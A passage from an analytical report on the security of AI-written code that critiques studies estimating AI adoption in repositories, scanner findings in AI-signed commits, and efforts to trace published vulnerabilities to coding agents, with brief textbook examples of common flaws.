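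Classifiers also perform poorly on code from AI tools that were missing from their training data. When trained without Claude Code commits, the classifier that had done best overall scored 0.524 on them, barely better than guessing. *Can we tell when AI wrote that code?*, an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes similar drops in performance when detectors are used on another programming language or another kind of code. It also reports that detectors made for ordinary text often flag human-written code as AI-generated.

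### Wang and colleagues' study of 1,000 repositories

Wang, Yu and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese technology company Tencent built the classifier in *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) from detectors of that kind. They applied it to the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, collecting every file that changed between January 2022 and mid-2025. They also collected more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs, pairing each piece of vulnerable code with its repair.

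The classifier combines five existing text detectors. If the most precise detector labels a file AI-written with more than 90% confidence, the classifier does too. Otherwise, it averages the scores from all five, counting the most precise detector's score twice, and labels the file AI-written if the average is at least 0.53.

To test this, Wang and colleagues assembled about 80,000 files. Half were human-written code from GitHub commits made between 2008 and 2010, and half were programs that 11 language models wrote for 165 tasks. On the 70% of files held back for the final test, the classifier had an accuracy of 71.8%, a precision of 71.6% and a recall of 72.2%.

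Across the 1,000 repositories, the detector flagged between 25% and 45% of files, depending on the language. TypeScript and C# had the highest rates and Java had the lowest. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that developers use AI more readily in languages with a clear, strict structure, and are more cautious where mistakes have serious consequences.

The abstract and discussion section of their paper contradict its results on where AI is used most. Both say that AI code is concentrated in tests, documentation and other routine work, while core logic remains mostly human-written. But the classifier flagged 34.5% of core-logic files and only 22.3% of test files, and the results section accordingly describes developers as more cautious about using AI for tests than for core logic.

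Farhad and Dass also misreport the main adoption rates from Wang and colleagues' study. They cite it as evidence that AI code appears in 20–30% of new commits and, on the next page, in about 2% of commits. The study's main rates are shares of files, not commits.

### Correcting for false positives

The test figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged 28.6% of the human-written files as AI-written. Half the test files were human-written, so the overall accuracy of 71.8% is the average of the accuracy on AI files (the recall, 72.2%) and the accuracy on human files, which must therefore be 71.4%. If the error rates were the same in real repositories, the classifier would report about 29% AI code in a project that contained none.

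There is a standard correction for this, which Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, derive for AI-written code. Medical researchers use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose that AI wrote 300 of 1,000 files. The classifier catches 72.2% of these, or 217, and wrongly flags 28.6% of the other 700, or 200. It flags 417 files in all, so the observed rate is 41.7%. To get back to the true share, one subtracts the false-positive rate and divides by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate:

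**true share = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)**

Here that is (41.7 − 28.6) / (72.2 − 28.6), or 30%. Wang and colleagues report their rates without this correction. They acknowledge that their findings depend on the classifier's accuracy, but leave the effect of its errors to future work. The table applies the correction to their figures.

| Type of file | Share flagged | Corrected share |
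|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.4% | 39% |
| C# | 45.4% | 38% |
| C | 27.3% | −3% |
| Java | 25.4% | −7% |
| Documentation | 38.6% | 23% |
| Core logic | 34.5% | 13% |
| Tests | 22.3% | −14% |
| Configuration and data | 9.7% | −43% |

A negative share is impossible, so the classifier must behave differently on real repositories than on the test set. The positive figures in the table are therefore not reliable estimates either. If the real false-positive rate were 20%, for instance, the corrected share would be 49% for TypeScript and 10% for Java.

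The classifier's error rates probably also vary between projects. If they were the same everywhere, it would flag about 28.6% of files in a project where AI wrote none of them and 72.2%, its recall, where AI wrote all of them. But it flagged only about 4% of files in the ten repositories with the lowest share flagged, and about 93% in the ten with the highest. The classifier may partly be detecting a project's house style.

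The test set gives reasons to expect such problems. Its human-written code dates from 2008–2010, at least 11 years before the code in the main study. It therefore could not include human-written TypeScript, which first appeared in 2012 and is the language with the highest reported AI rate. The team also removed documentation and configuration files from the human half, yet the study reports AI rates for both kinds of file.

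The trend over time is also odd. The reported rate peaked in the third quarter of 2022 for both compiled languages, such as C++, Rust and Java, and markup and configuration languages. For compiled languages, it then fell to about 19% in the first quarter of 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the study shows AI use falling just as the best-known AI tool became available. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers tried AI eagerly and then became more careful. Some early use is plausible because Copilot was already on sale, but classifier errors are a more likely explanation for such a high peak before ChatGPT. The study also reports that AI's "contribution", a separate measure, was 60–68% throughout 2022, well above the file rate for any language.

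### Who introduced the vulnerabilities?

Wang and colleagues use a classifier to attribute less than 25% of the vulnerabilities in their CVE collection to AI and the rest to people. AI's share is below the classifier's false-positive rate, so the classifier could have produced this result even if people had written all of the vulnerable code.

They then compare AI's share of the code that introduced vulnerabilities with its share of the code that fixed them. In every language, AI's share of introductions was higher, by 7.6 percentage points in C# and 0.4 points in Rust. But in a later section of the same paper, AI's share of fixes was 3–5 points higher than its share of introductions during 2022, and it remained higher in most of the following years. The paper does not reconcile the two results, so it doesn't show whether AI adds more vulnerabilities than it removes.

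The classifier flagged 50.7% of the cases of CWE-1236, in which an attacker hides a spreadsheet formula in exported data, and 43.1% of the cases of CWE-916, which concerns weak protection of stored passwords. Both rates are well above 28.6%, so the difference may be real. But these are the highest rates from a long list of weaknesses, and some would be high by chance.

The study found no significant difference in severity between vulnerabilities in AI-written and human-written code, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. But it found that attackers could reach 86.8% of the vulnerabilities in AI-written code over a network, compared with 80.8% of those in human-written code.

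Labeling errors make any real difference between the groups look smaller. In the example of 1,000 files, 200 of the 417 flagged files were really human-written. If 10% of AI files and 5% of human files contained a flaw, the flaw rate would be 7.6% among the flagged files and 5.7% among the others. AI files would then appear only about a third more likely to contain a flaw, when they were really twice as likely. The correction can recover the overall share of AI code, but it can't identify which files are mislabeled. Studies that trace published vulnerabilities to signed commits avoid most false positives, but they miss unsigned AI code.

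### Daniotti and colleagues' study of Python functions

Daniotti and colleagues applied their classifier more narrowly, only to Python functions in which a commit changed more than 80% of the lines. The human examples came mainly from GitHub code written in 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. For each example, one language model described in English what the function did, and a second model wrote a new function from that description. This allowed the classifier to compare human and AI code that did the same job. The researchers then used the correction above to turn the classifier's results into adoption rates.

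The final version, Daniotti (2026), published in *Science*, covers about 100,000 developers in the United States and samples from five other countries, with some 5 million functions from 2019 to 2024. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 and an average true-positive rate of 0.95. The main text does not give a false-positive rate, so readers cannot easily check the correction.

By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions from American developers, according to Daniotti. The rate was 23–24% in Germany and France, about 20% in India, and lower still in Russia and China. People new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

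These estimates are more believable than Wang and colleagues' because they change when one would expect. In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues estimate that the American share was 0% in 2020 and rose sharply after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the classifier flagged many more human functions in real projects than in its tests, the corrected rate for 2020 would be well above zero. The human examples also came from the same website and language as the code under study, and were only a few years older.

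The 29% estimate is far higher than the shares found in studies of signatures, such as 2.2% in C and C++ or 5.9% in Horikawa and colleagues' test. The figures cover different languages, years and units of code, so the gap doesn't measure how much AI code goes unsigned. But both signature shares are lower even though they include commits from 2025 and 2026, when coding agents were spreading fast, which suggests that most AI-written code has no signature.

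The classifier may miss AI-written code that a person then edited heavily, because its AI examples were complete functions straight from a model. Daniotti reports somewhat lower accuracy on code from newer models and from real conversations with AI tools, though retraining on the newer models' code helped. The 80% rule also leaves out small changes to existing functions, which can add or remove a vulnerability. Daniotti did not examine security and leaves the effect of AI on code quality to future research.

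## What flaws appear in repository commits labelled as AI-written?

Liu and colleagues scanned 302,579 commits signed by AI tools and found a possible security flaw in about 1.7% of them. That is far below the failure rates in laboratory tests, probably in part because most commits do nothing that could introduce a security flaw.

### Scanning each commit before and after

The commits come from 6,299 public repositories with at least 100 stars each, and are labelled as written with Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. Liu and colleagues examined only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files, excluding tests, documentation and configuration. They scanned each changed file before and after the commit, using Semgrep to find security problems and Pylint and ESLint to find other errors, such as undefined variables.

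Adding lines to a file moves old problems to new line numbers, so one scan can't simply be subtracted from the other. Suppose a file has an unsafe database query on line 40, and a commit adds three lines near the top, including a second unsafe query on line 6. The later scan reports lines 6 and 43. Liu and colleagues match warnings across the two scans if they have the same rule and message and are on the same or a nearby line, so lines 40 and 43 count as one old problem. The warning on line 6 has no match and is on a line the commit changed, so they count it as introduced. They count a warning from the first scan as fixed if it has no match in the second.

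This method can miss a commit that makes old code dangerous without changing it, for example by passing a user's input to a function that had only received fixed values.

Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. All 99 commits that they could verify had the right label, and 85.9% of 99 scanner warnings pointed to a real issue. But fewer than one in 20 warnings in the full data concerns security, so a sample of this size would normally contain about five security warnings, too few to estimate how often such warnings are real. The researchers also report a recall of 100%, but they sampled only code that the scanners had flagged, so this figure doesn't show whether the scanners missed any flaws.

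### What the scanners found

| Type of issue | Issues introduced | Share of issues | Commits affected | Share of commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | 1.7% |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 | 9.1% |

Most of the nearly half a million issues were code smells, which are habits that make a program harder to maintain, such as leaving variables unused or silently ignoring every error. The total is therefore a poor measure of security. Security issues occurred in about a quarter of the repositories, with an average of 4.4 in each affected commit.

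The commonest security warning, with 8,677 cases, was for path traversal in JavaScript and TypeScript. It concerns lines like this one:

```javascript
const file = path.join(uploadDir, name);
```

If `name` is `report.pdf`, the result is a file in the upload folder. If it is `../../secrets.txt`, each `..` moves up one folder, and the program may open a file the user should never see. An attacker can exploit this only if they can choose the name. On a web server, a stranger could choose it, but in a script that a developer runs on their own machine, the developer usually does.

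Unsafe format strings came second, with 4,792 cases. A JavaScript logging command treats `%s` in its first argument as a placeholder for the next value. If a program puts a username in that argument and someone registers a name containing `%s`, the log entry comes out garbled or misleading. This is much less serious than a stolen database, but this rule and the most common one together account for 59% of all the security issues.

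The next rule, with 1,212 cases, flags search patterns built from a variable, because a hostile pattern can keep a program busy for a very long time. The rule on starting another program produced 607 warnings, and the rule on raw database queries through SQLAlchemy, a Python library, produced 591. Of the top five rules, these two are the closest to the injection attacks that laboratory tests often use.

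Some of the security findings are as much about reliability as about break-ins. In December 2024, Devin added a web request with no time limit to a search tool, so the program could wait forever if the other server never answered. The line was still there when Liu and colleagues checked the latest version. Their 22,687 security findings include both risky patterns like this one and exploitable flaws, and the researchers do not estimate the share of each.

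The list of common flaws also depends on which files researchers scan. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs of developers' sessions with coding agents and ran Semgrep on the resulting commits. In a third of the flaws they found, the project's automated build identified an outside component by a version label, which the component's owner could later attach to different code. This kind of flaw is absent from Liu and colleagues' list. Such references usually sit in configuration files, which Liu and colleagues left out. Path joining in JavaScript was the second most common flaw in the session data, at 13%.

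### Flaws fixed and flaws that remain

AI tools also remove flaws. The commits in Liu and colleagues' study fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed. The researchers suggest that the tools are good at simple, repetitive tidying and worse at changes that require understanding how the program behaves.

Another explanation is that new code brings new warnings whoever writes it. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, some developers used an agent for advice but wrote all the committed code themselves. Their commits introduced 0.12 security findings per 1,000 added lines and fixed 0.04, a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1.5 is therefore not evidence that AI tools do worse than people, though the projects and scanning rules differ too much to show that they do better.

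Liu and colleagues report no human baseline, because unmarked commits may contain AI-written code. Other researchers have accepted that risk and compared agents' work with people's. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) ran a similar before-and-after scan on 182 repositories and found more security weaknesses in agents' contributions. The types of weakness may not differ much, however. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compared pull requests, found no type significantly more common in agents' work overall. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones.

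Liu and colleagues checked whether each introduced issue was still present in the latest version of its repository. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. This figure covers issues of every type, and they do not give a separate rate for security issues.

The share of issues still present hardly depends on their age. It is 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, and it peaks at 28.2% in between. Perhaps developers fix most issues soon after a commit or not at all. The age groups also come from different periods, when the tools and the projects using them were different.

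Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved even if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, so a resolved issue was not necessarily repaired. The accuracy figures from their manual check also imply that their software had marked 45 of the 99 sampled issues as surviving, about twice the 22.7% share in the full data. The sample came from a small set of commits, so it may be unusual. But the average affected commit introduced 17 issues, and a few very large commits that developers later discarded could lower the overall rate. In that case, issues from ordinary commits would survive more often than 22.7% of the time.

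The number of surviving issues passed 100,000 in February 2026. Commits labelled as AI-written had multiplied since mid-2025, so this total would have risen even if the average commit had introduced fewer issues.

### Code that credits an AI tool in a comment

Before signed commits were common, researchers searched for comments in which programmers credited an AI tool. Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, searched for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" and collected 733 Python and JavaScript files, mostly from 2022 and 2023 and nearly all credited to Copilot. They scanned each file with CodeQL and a second tool made for its language. Two of the researchers then removed false positives and warnings about code that Copilot had not written by checking the results by hand.

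Fu and colleagues found weaknesses in 200 files, or 27.3%. That is close to some laboratory results, but they defined weaknesses broadly. The most common type, with 114 of the 628 cases, was using random numbers that an attacker might predict. This is serious if the number protects an account, but usually harmless if it decides where an enemy appears in a game. Game code was especially prone to this weakness. The study also counted code that never runs and functions called with the wrong number of values. Both are in MITRE's catalogue but often have no effect on security.

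The easiest weaknesses to repair were often the less dangerous ones. In Fu and colleagues' repair experiment, Copilot Chat at best fixed 54 of 55 cases of predictable random numbers, but none of 15 cases that might let an attacker run system commands.

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, ran a larger search of the same kind in February 2024. It returned 59,677 distinct files. Before scanning, the researchers removed documentation, which made up 39% of the files. They kept 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, about 95% of them attributed to ChatGPT. They excluded another 586 because the search phrase was not in a comment. In nearly half of these, the word "from" was part of an instruction that imports other code.

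CodeQL found no weakness in 87.9% of the remaining 7,117 files. The other 861 files contained 4,241 weaknesses of 77 types. The weakness rate was 16–19% for Python, about 9% for JavaScript, and lower still for TypeScript.

The rate of 12.1% is less than half the rate Fu and colleagues found, but this does not show that ChatGPT writes safer code than Copilot. Fu and colleagues counted a file if either of two scanners found a weakness, while Schreiber and Tippe used only CodeQL. Schreiber and Tippe also treated everything below the crediting comment as AI-written, although the first weakness was typically 43 lines below that comment, where a person could well have written the code.

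People who credit an AI tool in a comment may not be typical of those who use one. Schreiber and Tippe suspect that their sample over-represents coursework and code by less experienced programmers, which might have more flaws than professional software.

### C and C++ functions

C and C++ programs often manage computer memory directly, so mistakes in them can have more serious consequences. Farhad and Dass ran three scanners on 21,430 C and C++ functions from commits labelled as AI-written in 226 repositories. They labelled a function vulnerable if at least two scanners flagged it (1,540 functions, or 7.2%) and uncertain if only one did (2,679, or 12.5%). In total, at least one scanner flagged 19.7% of the functions.

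Nearly two thirds of the functions labelled vulnerable have one of two closely related memory weaknesses. A typical case looks like this:

```c
char name[16];
strcpy(name, input);
```

The first line reserves 16 bytes. The second copies all of `input` there, however long it is, so anything past the sixteenth byte overwrites the memory that follows. An attacker who controls `input` may be able to crash the program or take it over. The two lines are safe if earlier code has limited the length of `input`.

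A scanner that examines only this function can't detect a length check elsewhere. Agreement between two of the three scanners does little to rule out this error, because all three look largely for calls to functions considered dangerous and can easily be wrong in the same way. Farhad and Dass inspected 100 of the flagged functions and report that they usually agreed with each other, but not how many they judged to be vulnerable.

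The result also depends heavily on a few projects. Serial Studio, a program for displaying data from electronic devices, accounted for 6,159 of the functions, 3.4% of which were labelled vulnerable. Without it, the overall rate would be 8.7%. In the next largest project, a programming language called Nature, the rate was 20%.

### Pull requests without discussion

In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) studied 4,762 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to Python projects with more than 100 stars and that developers had merged or closed without comment. OpenAI's Codex wrote 4,557 of them, so the results are mainly about Codex. The researchers ran Semgrep on the whole project before and after each change. For rejected pull requests, they merged the change into their own copy of the project to see what it would have done.

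The number of security warnings stayed the same in 98.5% of cases. This is limited evidence of safety, because a pull request that removes one unsafe query and adds another also leaves the total unchanged.

Hasan and colleagues also counted introduced and fixed warnings separately, but those figures look unreliable. For most groups of pull requests, the share that introduced the most common weakness is almost identical to the share that fixed it. A more likely explanation than the researchers' own, coincidence, is that their method counts an old warning as fixed and a new one as introduced whenever code moves. Their results for duplicated code support this, since 93.3% of the accepted Codex pull requests were counted as introducing some and 93.1% as fixing some. The unchanged total is probably more trustworthy, although it can hide new warnings that are offset by fixes.

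Many of these changes were also simple. About 60% did not alter the project's cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many separate paths a program can take. Such changes give an agent few chances to introduce a security flaw.

### Why repository rates are lower than laboratory rates

| Code examined | Unit | Share with a security finding |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commits in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, to early 2026 | Commit | 1.7% |
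| C and C++ from labelled commits, 2022–26 | Function | 7.2% |
| Files mostly crediting ChatGPT, to February 2024 | File | 12.1% |
| Files mostly crediting Copilot, mostly 2022–23 | File | 27.3% |

All these rates are below the 40% that Pearce and colleagues found in the laboratory and the 44% that Veracode found. One likely reason is that each of those test tasks creates an opportunity for a particular security flaw, while much ordinary work, such as adding a button or correcting a calculation, does not.

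Suppose AI tools also fail 44% of the time in real projects when a commit involves a security-sensitive choice. Then only about 4% of commits would need to involve such a choice for 1.7% of all commits to introduce flaws. Nobody has measured the real share. The closest figure comes from *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026), which identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 by agents, or about 2%. But that leaves out changes that affect security but have another purpose, like the data-refresh feature in Data Formulator.

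Flaw rates also depend on the size of the unit being measured. A test task usually produces a complete function or program, while a commit may change a single line. A file offers more opportunities for mistakes than most commits, which is one reason the studies of files report higher rates.

Some of the gap comes from the scanners. Blain and Noiseux's solver-based software flagged far more of their test programs than Semgrep or Bandit did, so a repository study that relies on Semgrep would report a low rate of flaws even if developers had committed those same programs.

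Developers may also remove flawed code before they commit it. Baumann and colleagues tracked code from the agent's first draft to the final commit and found that only 59.4% of agent-written lines reached the commit. People deleted about 30%, and agents rewrote most of the rest themselves. However, discarding code lowers the rate of flaws only if people discard insecure lines more often than secure ones. A developer who rejects a feature because it doesn't work or looks wrong removes both secure and insecure lines. The session data do not show which lines had security flaws before the commit, so the effect of this filtering is unknown.

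## How many published vulnerabilities have been traced to AI-written code?

The most recent count is 78, from *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by SSLab, a security research group at Georgia Tech. The group examined 46,831 advisories from May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026. Advisories are public notices about vulnerabilities, usually with a CVE number, a number from GitHub's own database, or both. In one of the 78 cases, anyone could become an administrator of the program MyTube by registering a passkey without logging in. The faulty code carried Claude Code's signature.

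The 78 cases are about 0.17% of the advisories. That percentage is an unreliable estimate of AI's share of published vulnerabilities, because the tracker can't determine who wrote the faulty code in most of the other advisories.

### From the advisory back to the author

The tracker collects advisories in bulk from public databases, including GitHub's and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It then looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability. Many advisories link to the fix. For others, the software searches GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's number, according to Vibe Security Radar's method page. It found a fix for only 24% of the advisories, or about 11,200. It can't trace flaws in closed-source products because outsiders can't inspect their history.

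The tracker then looks for the commit that introduced the vulnerability. Because fixes often include unrelated changes, a language model first picks out the files that matter for security. The tracker uses a version of SZZ, a method named after its three inventors' initials. SZZ runs `git blame` on the lines that the fix deleted or changed to find the commit that last changed each one. The method rests on the assumption that this commit introduced the flaw.

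Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* then checks each suspect commit for signatures of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or an agent's email address. It ignores ordinary automation accounts like Dependabot, which updates outside components. When a project combines several commits into one, the tracker uses GitHub's records to recover the originals, according to its README (introductory file).

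Finally, a model investigates whether the signed commit contributed to the vulnerability. It uses the fix to identify what went wrong, then compares that with what the commit did. According to the README, a quick screening with a precision of about 80% is followed by an agent that can make up to 50 tool calls to read the project's files and history. According to developer notes for *Vibe Security Radar*, this single agent replaced an earlier vote among three models. The team also audits selected cases, but neither the README nor the method page gives an error rate for the final verdicts.

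The agent checks whether AI-written code "helped cause" the vulnerability. This is a broader test than the dashboard's description suggests, which says that AI-generated code introduced the vulnerability. If a person and an AI tool each contributed part of a flaw, it could count as one full AI case.

### How line history can point to the wrong commit

In an invented example, an agent writes this unsafe query in January:

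```python
rows = db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM {table}")
```

In February, a person puts the line inside an `if` block, indenting it by four spaces. In March, the maintainers discover the flaw and fix it. Standard `git blame` lists the February commit as the last one to change the line, so SZZ attributes the agent's mistake to the person. SZZ would make the opposite error if a person had written the query and an agent had indented it.

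*AgenticSZZ* (2026) gives such whitespace changes as one reason the real origin can be older than the blamed commit. The origin can also be newer, for instance when someone changes a configuration setting and exposes a previously harmless problem in old code.

SZZ can identify the wrong commit when the lines deleted by a fix are not the faulty ones. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes a fix for a flaw that let ksmbd, a file-sharing service in the Linux kernel, write past the end of a block of memory. The fix deleted an `if` statement, so SZZ traced the flaw to that statement and identified the wrong commit.

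A fix may also add lines without deleting any. If a function lets anyone remove an account, the repair could be two new lines that check whether the user is an administrator. New lines have no earlier history to trace. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that SZZ often fails when the fixing and introducing commits don't overlap. This is a problem for the Georgia Tech tracker because several of its latest cases involve missing or faulty permission checks.

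Language models can improve the tracing. *MAS-SZZ* (2026) uses model-based agents to work out the cause of a vulnerability before tracing it back. The agents scored up to 65% higher than the best version of SZZ on F1, which combines precision and recall.

The Georgia Tech tracker uses its investigator only after SZZ has traced a flaw to a commit with an AI signature. The investigator can therefore rule out cases where an AI agent only indented the faulty line. But if an agent wrote the flaw and a person later indented the line, SZZ points to the person's commit, which has no AI signature, and the case is never investigated. The remaining tracing errors probably make the count too low.

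### Monthly counts

The tracker found few cases at first. In August 2025 it linked only two vulnerabilities to Claude Code, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. One of them, a path traversal flaw in n8n-workflows, had a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* counts about 18 published vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* lists 6 for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. These add up to 74, the same total The Register reports as of March 20, out of 43,849 advisories. The March figure therefore covers only the first 20 days of the month.

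Claude Code's 27 cases are all from March, though some secondary reports attribute them to the whole period. The Register lists 27 cases for Claude Code, four for Copilot, two for Devin and one each for Aether and Cursor, which add up to the March total of 35.

Part of the increase came from a surge in advisories of every kind. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted at most 422 GitHub-reviewed advisories in any month of 2025, but at least 1,366 in March 2026. That is more than a threefold rise, while the tracker's cases rose more than tenfold, from two or three a month to 35. Growth in the amount of AI-written code could explain much of the remaining increase, even if the tools were making no more mistakes per line than before.

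One project, OpenClaw, accounts for about 20 of the 74 cases and five of the ten most recent cases on the dashboard. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people can control through chat apps.

The AI-linked vulnerabilities are about as severe as others. Georgia Tech rates 14 of the 74 as critical and 25 as high, a combined 53%. In the group of recent advisories that Segal and colleagues use for comparison, 50.3% are critical or high.

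### Why tools that sign their work look worse

If two AI tools had each introduced 100 published vulnerabilities, but the first signed 90% of its commits and the second signed 5%, the tracker would find about 90 of the first tool's vulnerabilities and about five of the second's, even with perfect tracing.

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. Users can change or remove the signature, but Claude Code is still far easier to detect. People also use it heavily, which gives it more chances to introduce flaws. The March count of 27 vulnerabilities for Claude Code and four for Copilot therefore doesn't show that Claude Code writes less secure code.

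A fairer comparison would divide each tool's cases by the number of commits it had signed, because unsigned work would be missing from both numbers. It would still require the signed commits to resemble the unsigned ones, and the tools to be used on similar projects.

The same bias affects comparisons between projects. A project whose maintainers strip out AI signatures looks better in the tracker than an otherwise similar project that discloses its use of AI.

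### The estimate of 400 to 700 cases

Hanqing Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times what the tracker detects, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. Zhao's main evidence is OpenClaw, a project that had more than 300 advisories. Zhao believes its developers relied heavily on AI, but they had removed most of the signatures, so the tracker could confirm only about 20 cases.

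If AI-written code caused all 300, the tracker found one in 15 of them. At that ratio, the 74 confirmed cases would imply a total of about 1,100. Zhao's range is lower, so it already allows for less AI use being hidden in other projects than in OpenClaw.

However, OpenClaw could account for most of the lower estimate. Replacing its 20 confirmed cases with 300 raises the total from 74 to 354, even if no other project has hidden cases. To reach 700, the other projects would need about 400 cases, compared with the 54 the tracker has confirmed. Zhao gives no figures for hidden AI use in those projects. The true number is very likely above 78, but the multiplier is only a rough guess because it comes largely from one unusual project.

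Zhao also points out that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. Zhao told The Register that if AI had caused only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities, its code would be "orders of magnitude safer than human-written code", which is not credible.

This is a good reason to think that cases are missing, but the comparison exaggerates how many. AI-linked cases make up about 0.7% of the advisories with a fix to trace, not 0.17%. The 4% figure also describes commits from early 2026, while a vulnerability enters the count only after somebody has written, released, found and published it, which can take years. Many of the flaws in the advisories were probably older than Claude Code. Even with perfect detection, AI would therefore have a smaller share of published vulnerabilities than of current commits, and the count will keep rising as people find and publish flaws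 in recent code.

The Georgia Tech team plans to identify AI-written code by its style, so it won't depend on signatures. Wang and colleagues have already applied a classifier to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. But classifiers can mistake human-written code for AI-written code, so a style detector would need a low false-positive rate to improve on the present count.

### Agents in the commits that fix vulnerabilities

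AI tools also help repair published vulnerabilities. Segal and colleagues collected all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by September 23, 2026, and looked for signs of coding agents in the commits that the advisories cite. Finding a flaw's fix is easier than finding its origin, because the advisory often links to the fix.

Their software first matched 498 advisories. Two of the researchers checked the matches and removed 29 because the software had mistaken human co-authors named Devin for the AI coding tool Devin. One of them had contributed to commits behind 32 advisories in a single project, but four of those stayed in because the commits also carried an explicit "AI-assisted" statement.

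Of the 469 remaining advisories, 448 cite a commit that credits an AI tool. The other 21 cite a commit that added an agent's instruction or configuration file, which is much weaker evidence that an agent worked on the fix.

| Year | Advisories with signs of an agent in a cited commit | Share of reviewed advisories |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 0.05% |
| 2025 | 36 | 1.0% |
| 2026, to September 23 | 431 | 4.1% |

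The monthly share reached 6.4–9.9% between July and September 2026. These are minimum figures for agent use, since unsigned work is missing here too. Agents may not have made all of the repairs counted, because a cited commit may contain a test or a release note instead of the fix, and a person may have rewritten the agent's code. The study did not test whether the fixes worked.

Claude leads in fixes as well as flaws. It appears in 306 of the 448 advisories with a credited tool (68%), followed by Copilot with 57 and Cursor with 42. This is to be expected if Claude leads mainly because many people use it and it adds its name to the code it writes.

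Advisories with signs of an agent have a somewhat different mix of vulnerability types from others from the same months. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf, accounts for 11.1% of the advisories with signs of an agent and 5.4% of the others. Cross-site scripting accounts for 3.8% and 7.6%, respectively. These figures describe flaws that agents may have helped to fix, regardless of who introduced them. The differences could simply reflect the kinds of projects that adopted agents early.

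The totals of 469 fixes and 78 introduced vulnerabilities cover different periods, so they don't show that agents fix six times as many vulnerabilities as they introduce. The tracker's count stops in March 2026, and most of the growth in signed fixes came later. For 2025, the figures are 36 fixes and about 18 introduced vulnerabilities, although the tracker's coverage began only in May. The ranges that Segal and colleagues give for early 2026 imply between 25 and 63 fixes in March, compared with the 35 introduced vulnerabilities the tracker had found by March 20. Missing signatures affect both counts, and tracing errors mainly affect the count of introduced vulnerabilities, so the true ratio is unknown.

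The study measured how long GitHub took to review an advisory after its first publication. The average was 21.95 days for advisories with signs of an agent, compared with 35.23 days for advisories published between July 2022 and August 2025. This difference does not show that agents speed up the handling of vulnerabilities, because the study did not measure how long repairs took.

Most of that gap comes from the route by which advisories reached GitHub. Maintainers can publish them on GitHub directly, or GitHub can take them from the NVD. In the older group, the direct route took 23.79 days on average and the NVD route took 44.34. Only 44.3% of the older advisories took the direct route, against 82.5% of those with signs of an agent. If the older group had used the two routes in the newer proportions, its average would have been:

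**0.825 × 23.79 + 0.175 × 44.34 = 27.39 days**

This accounts for 7.84 days of the 13.28-day difference between the groups. The rest depends on a few extremely long delays in the older group. Advisories with signs of an agent were delayed 2.49 days longer on average than others from the same months, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Vulnerabilities that AI finds

An AI tool can also find a vulnerability that it neither wrote nor fixed. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports a Google finding that 50% of the vulnerabilities AI had probably discovered allowed remote code execution (an attacker running their own code on someone else's machine), compared with 26% of other vulnerabilities.

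Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines how AI is changing the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, whoever wrote the code. This finding is therefore not about AI-written code, despite the title of Trent's post. According to Trent, Google attributes the difference partly to researchers using their agents on critical infrastructure, where they are more likely to find serious flaws.

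## Is AI-assisted code less secure than code people write alone?

Experiments that give programmers the same task with and without an AI assistant have had mixed results on whether assistants make code less secure. One from 2022 found that they probably do, another from the same year found little difference, and two from 2026 found no significant effect. Comparisons of existing code usually find more flaws in AI-written code, but the two groups of code often differ in other ways too.

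### Five short security tasks

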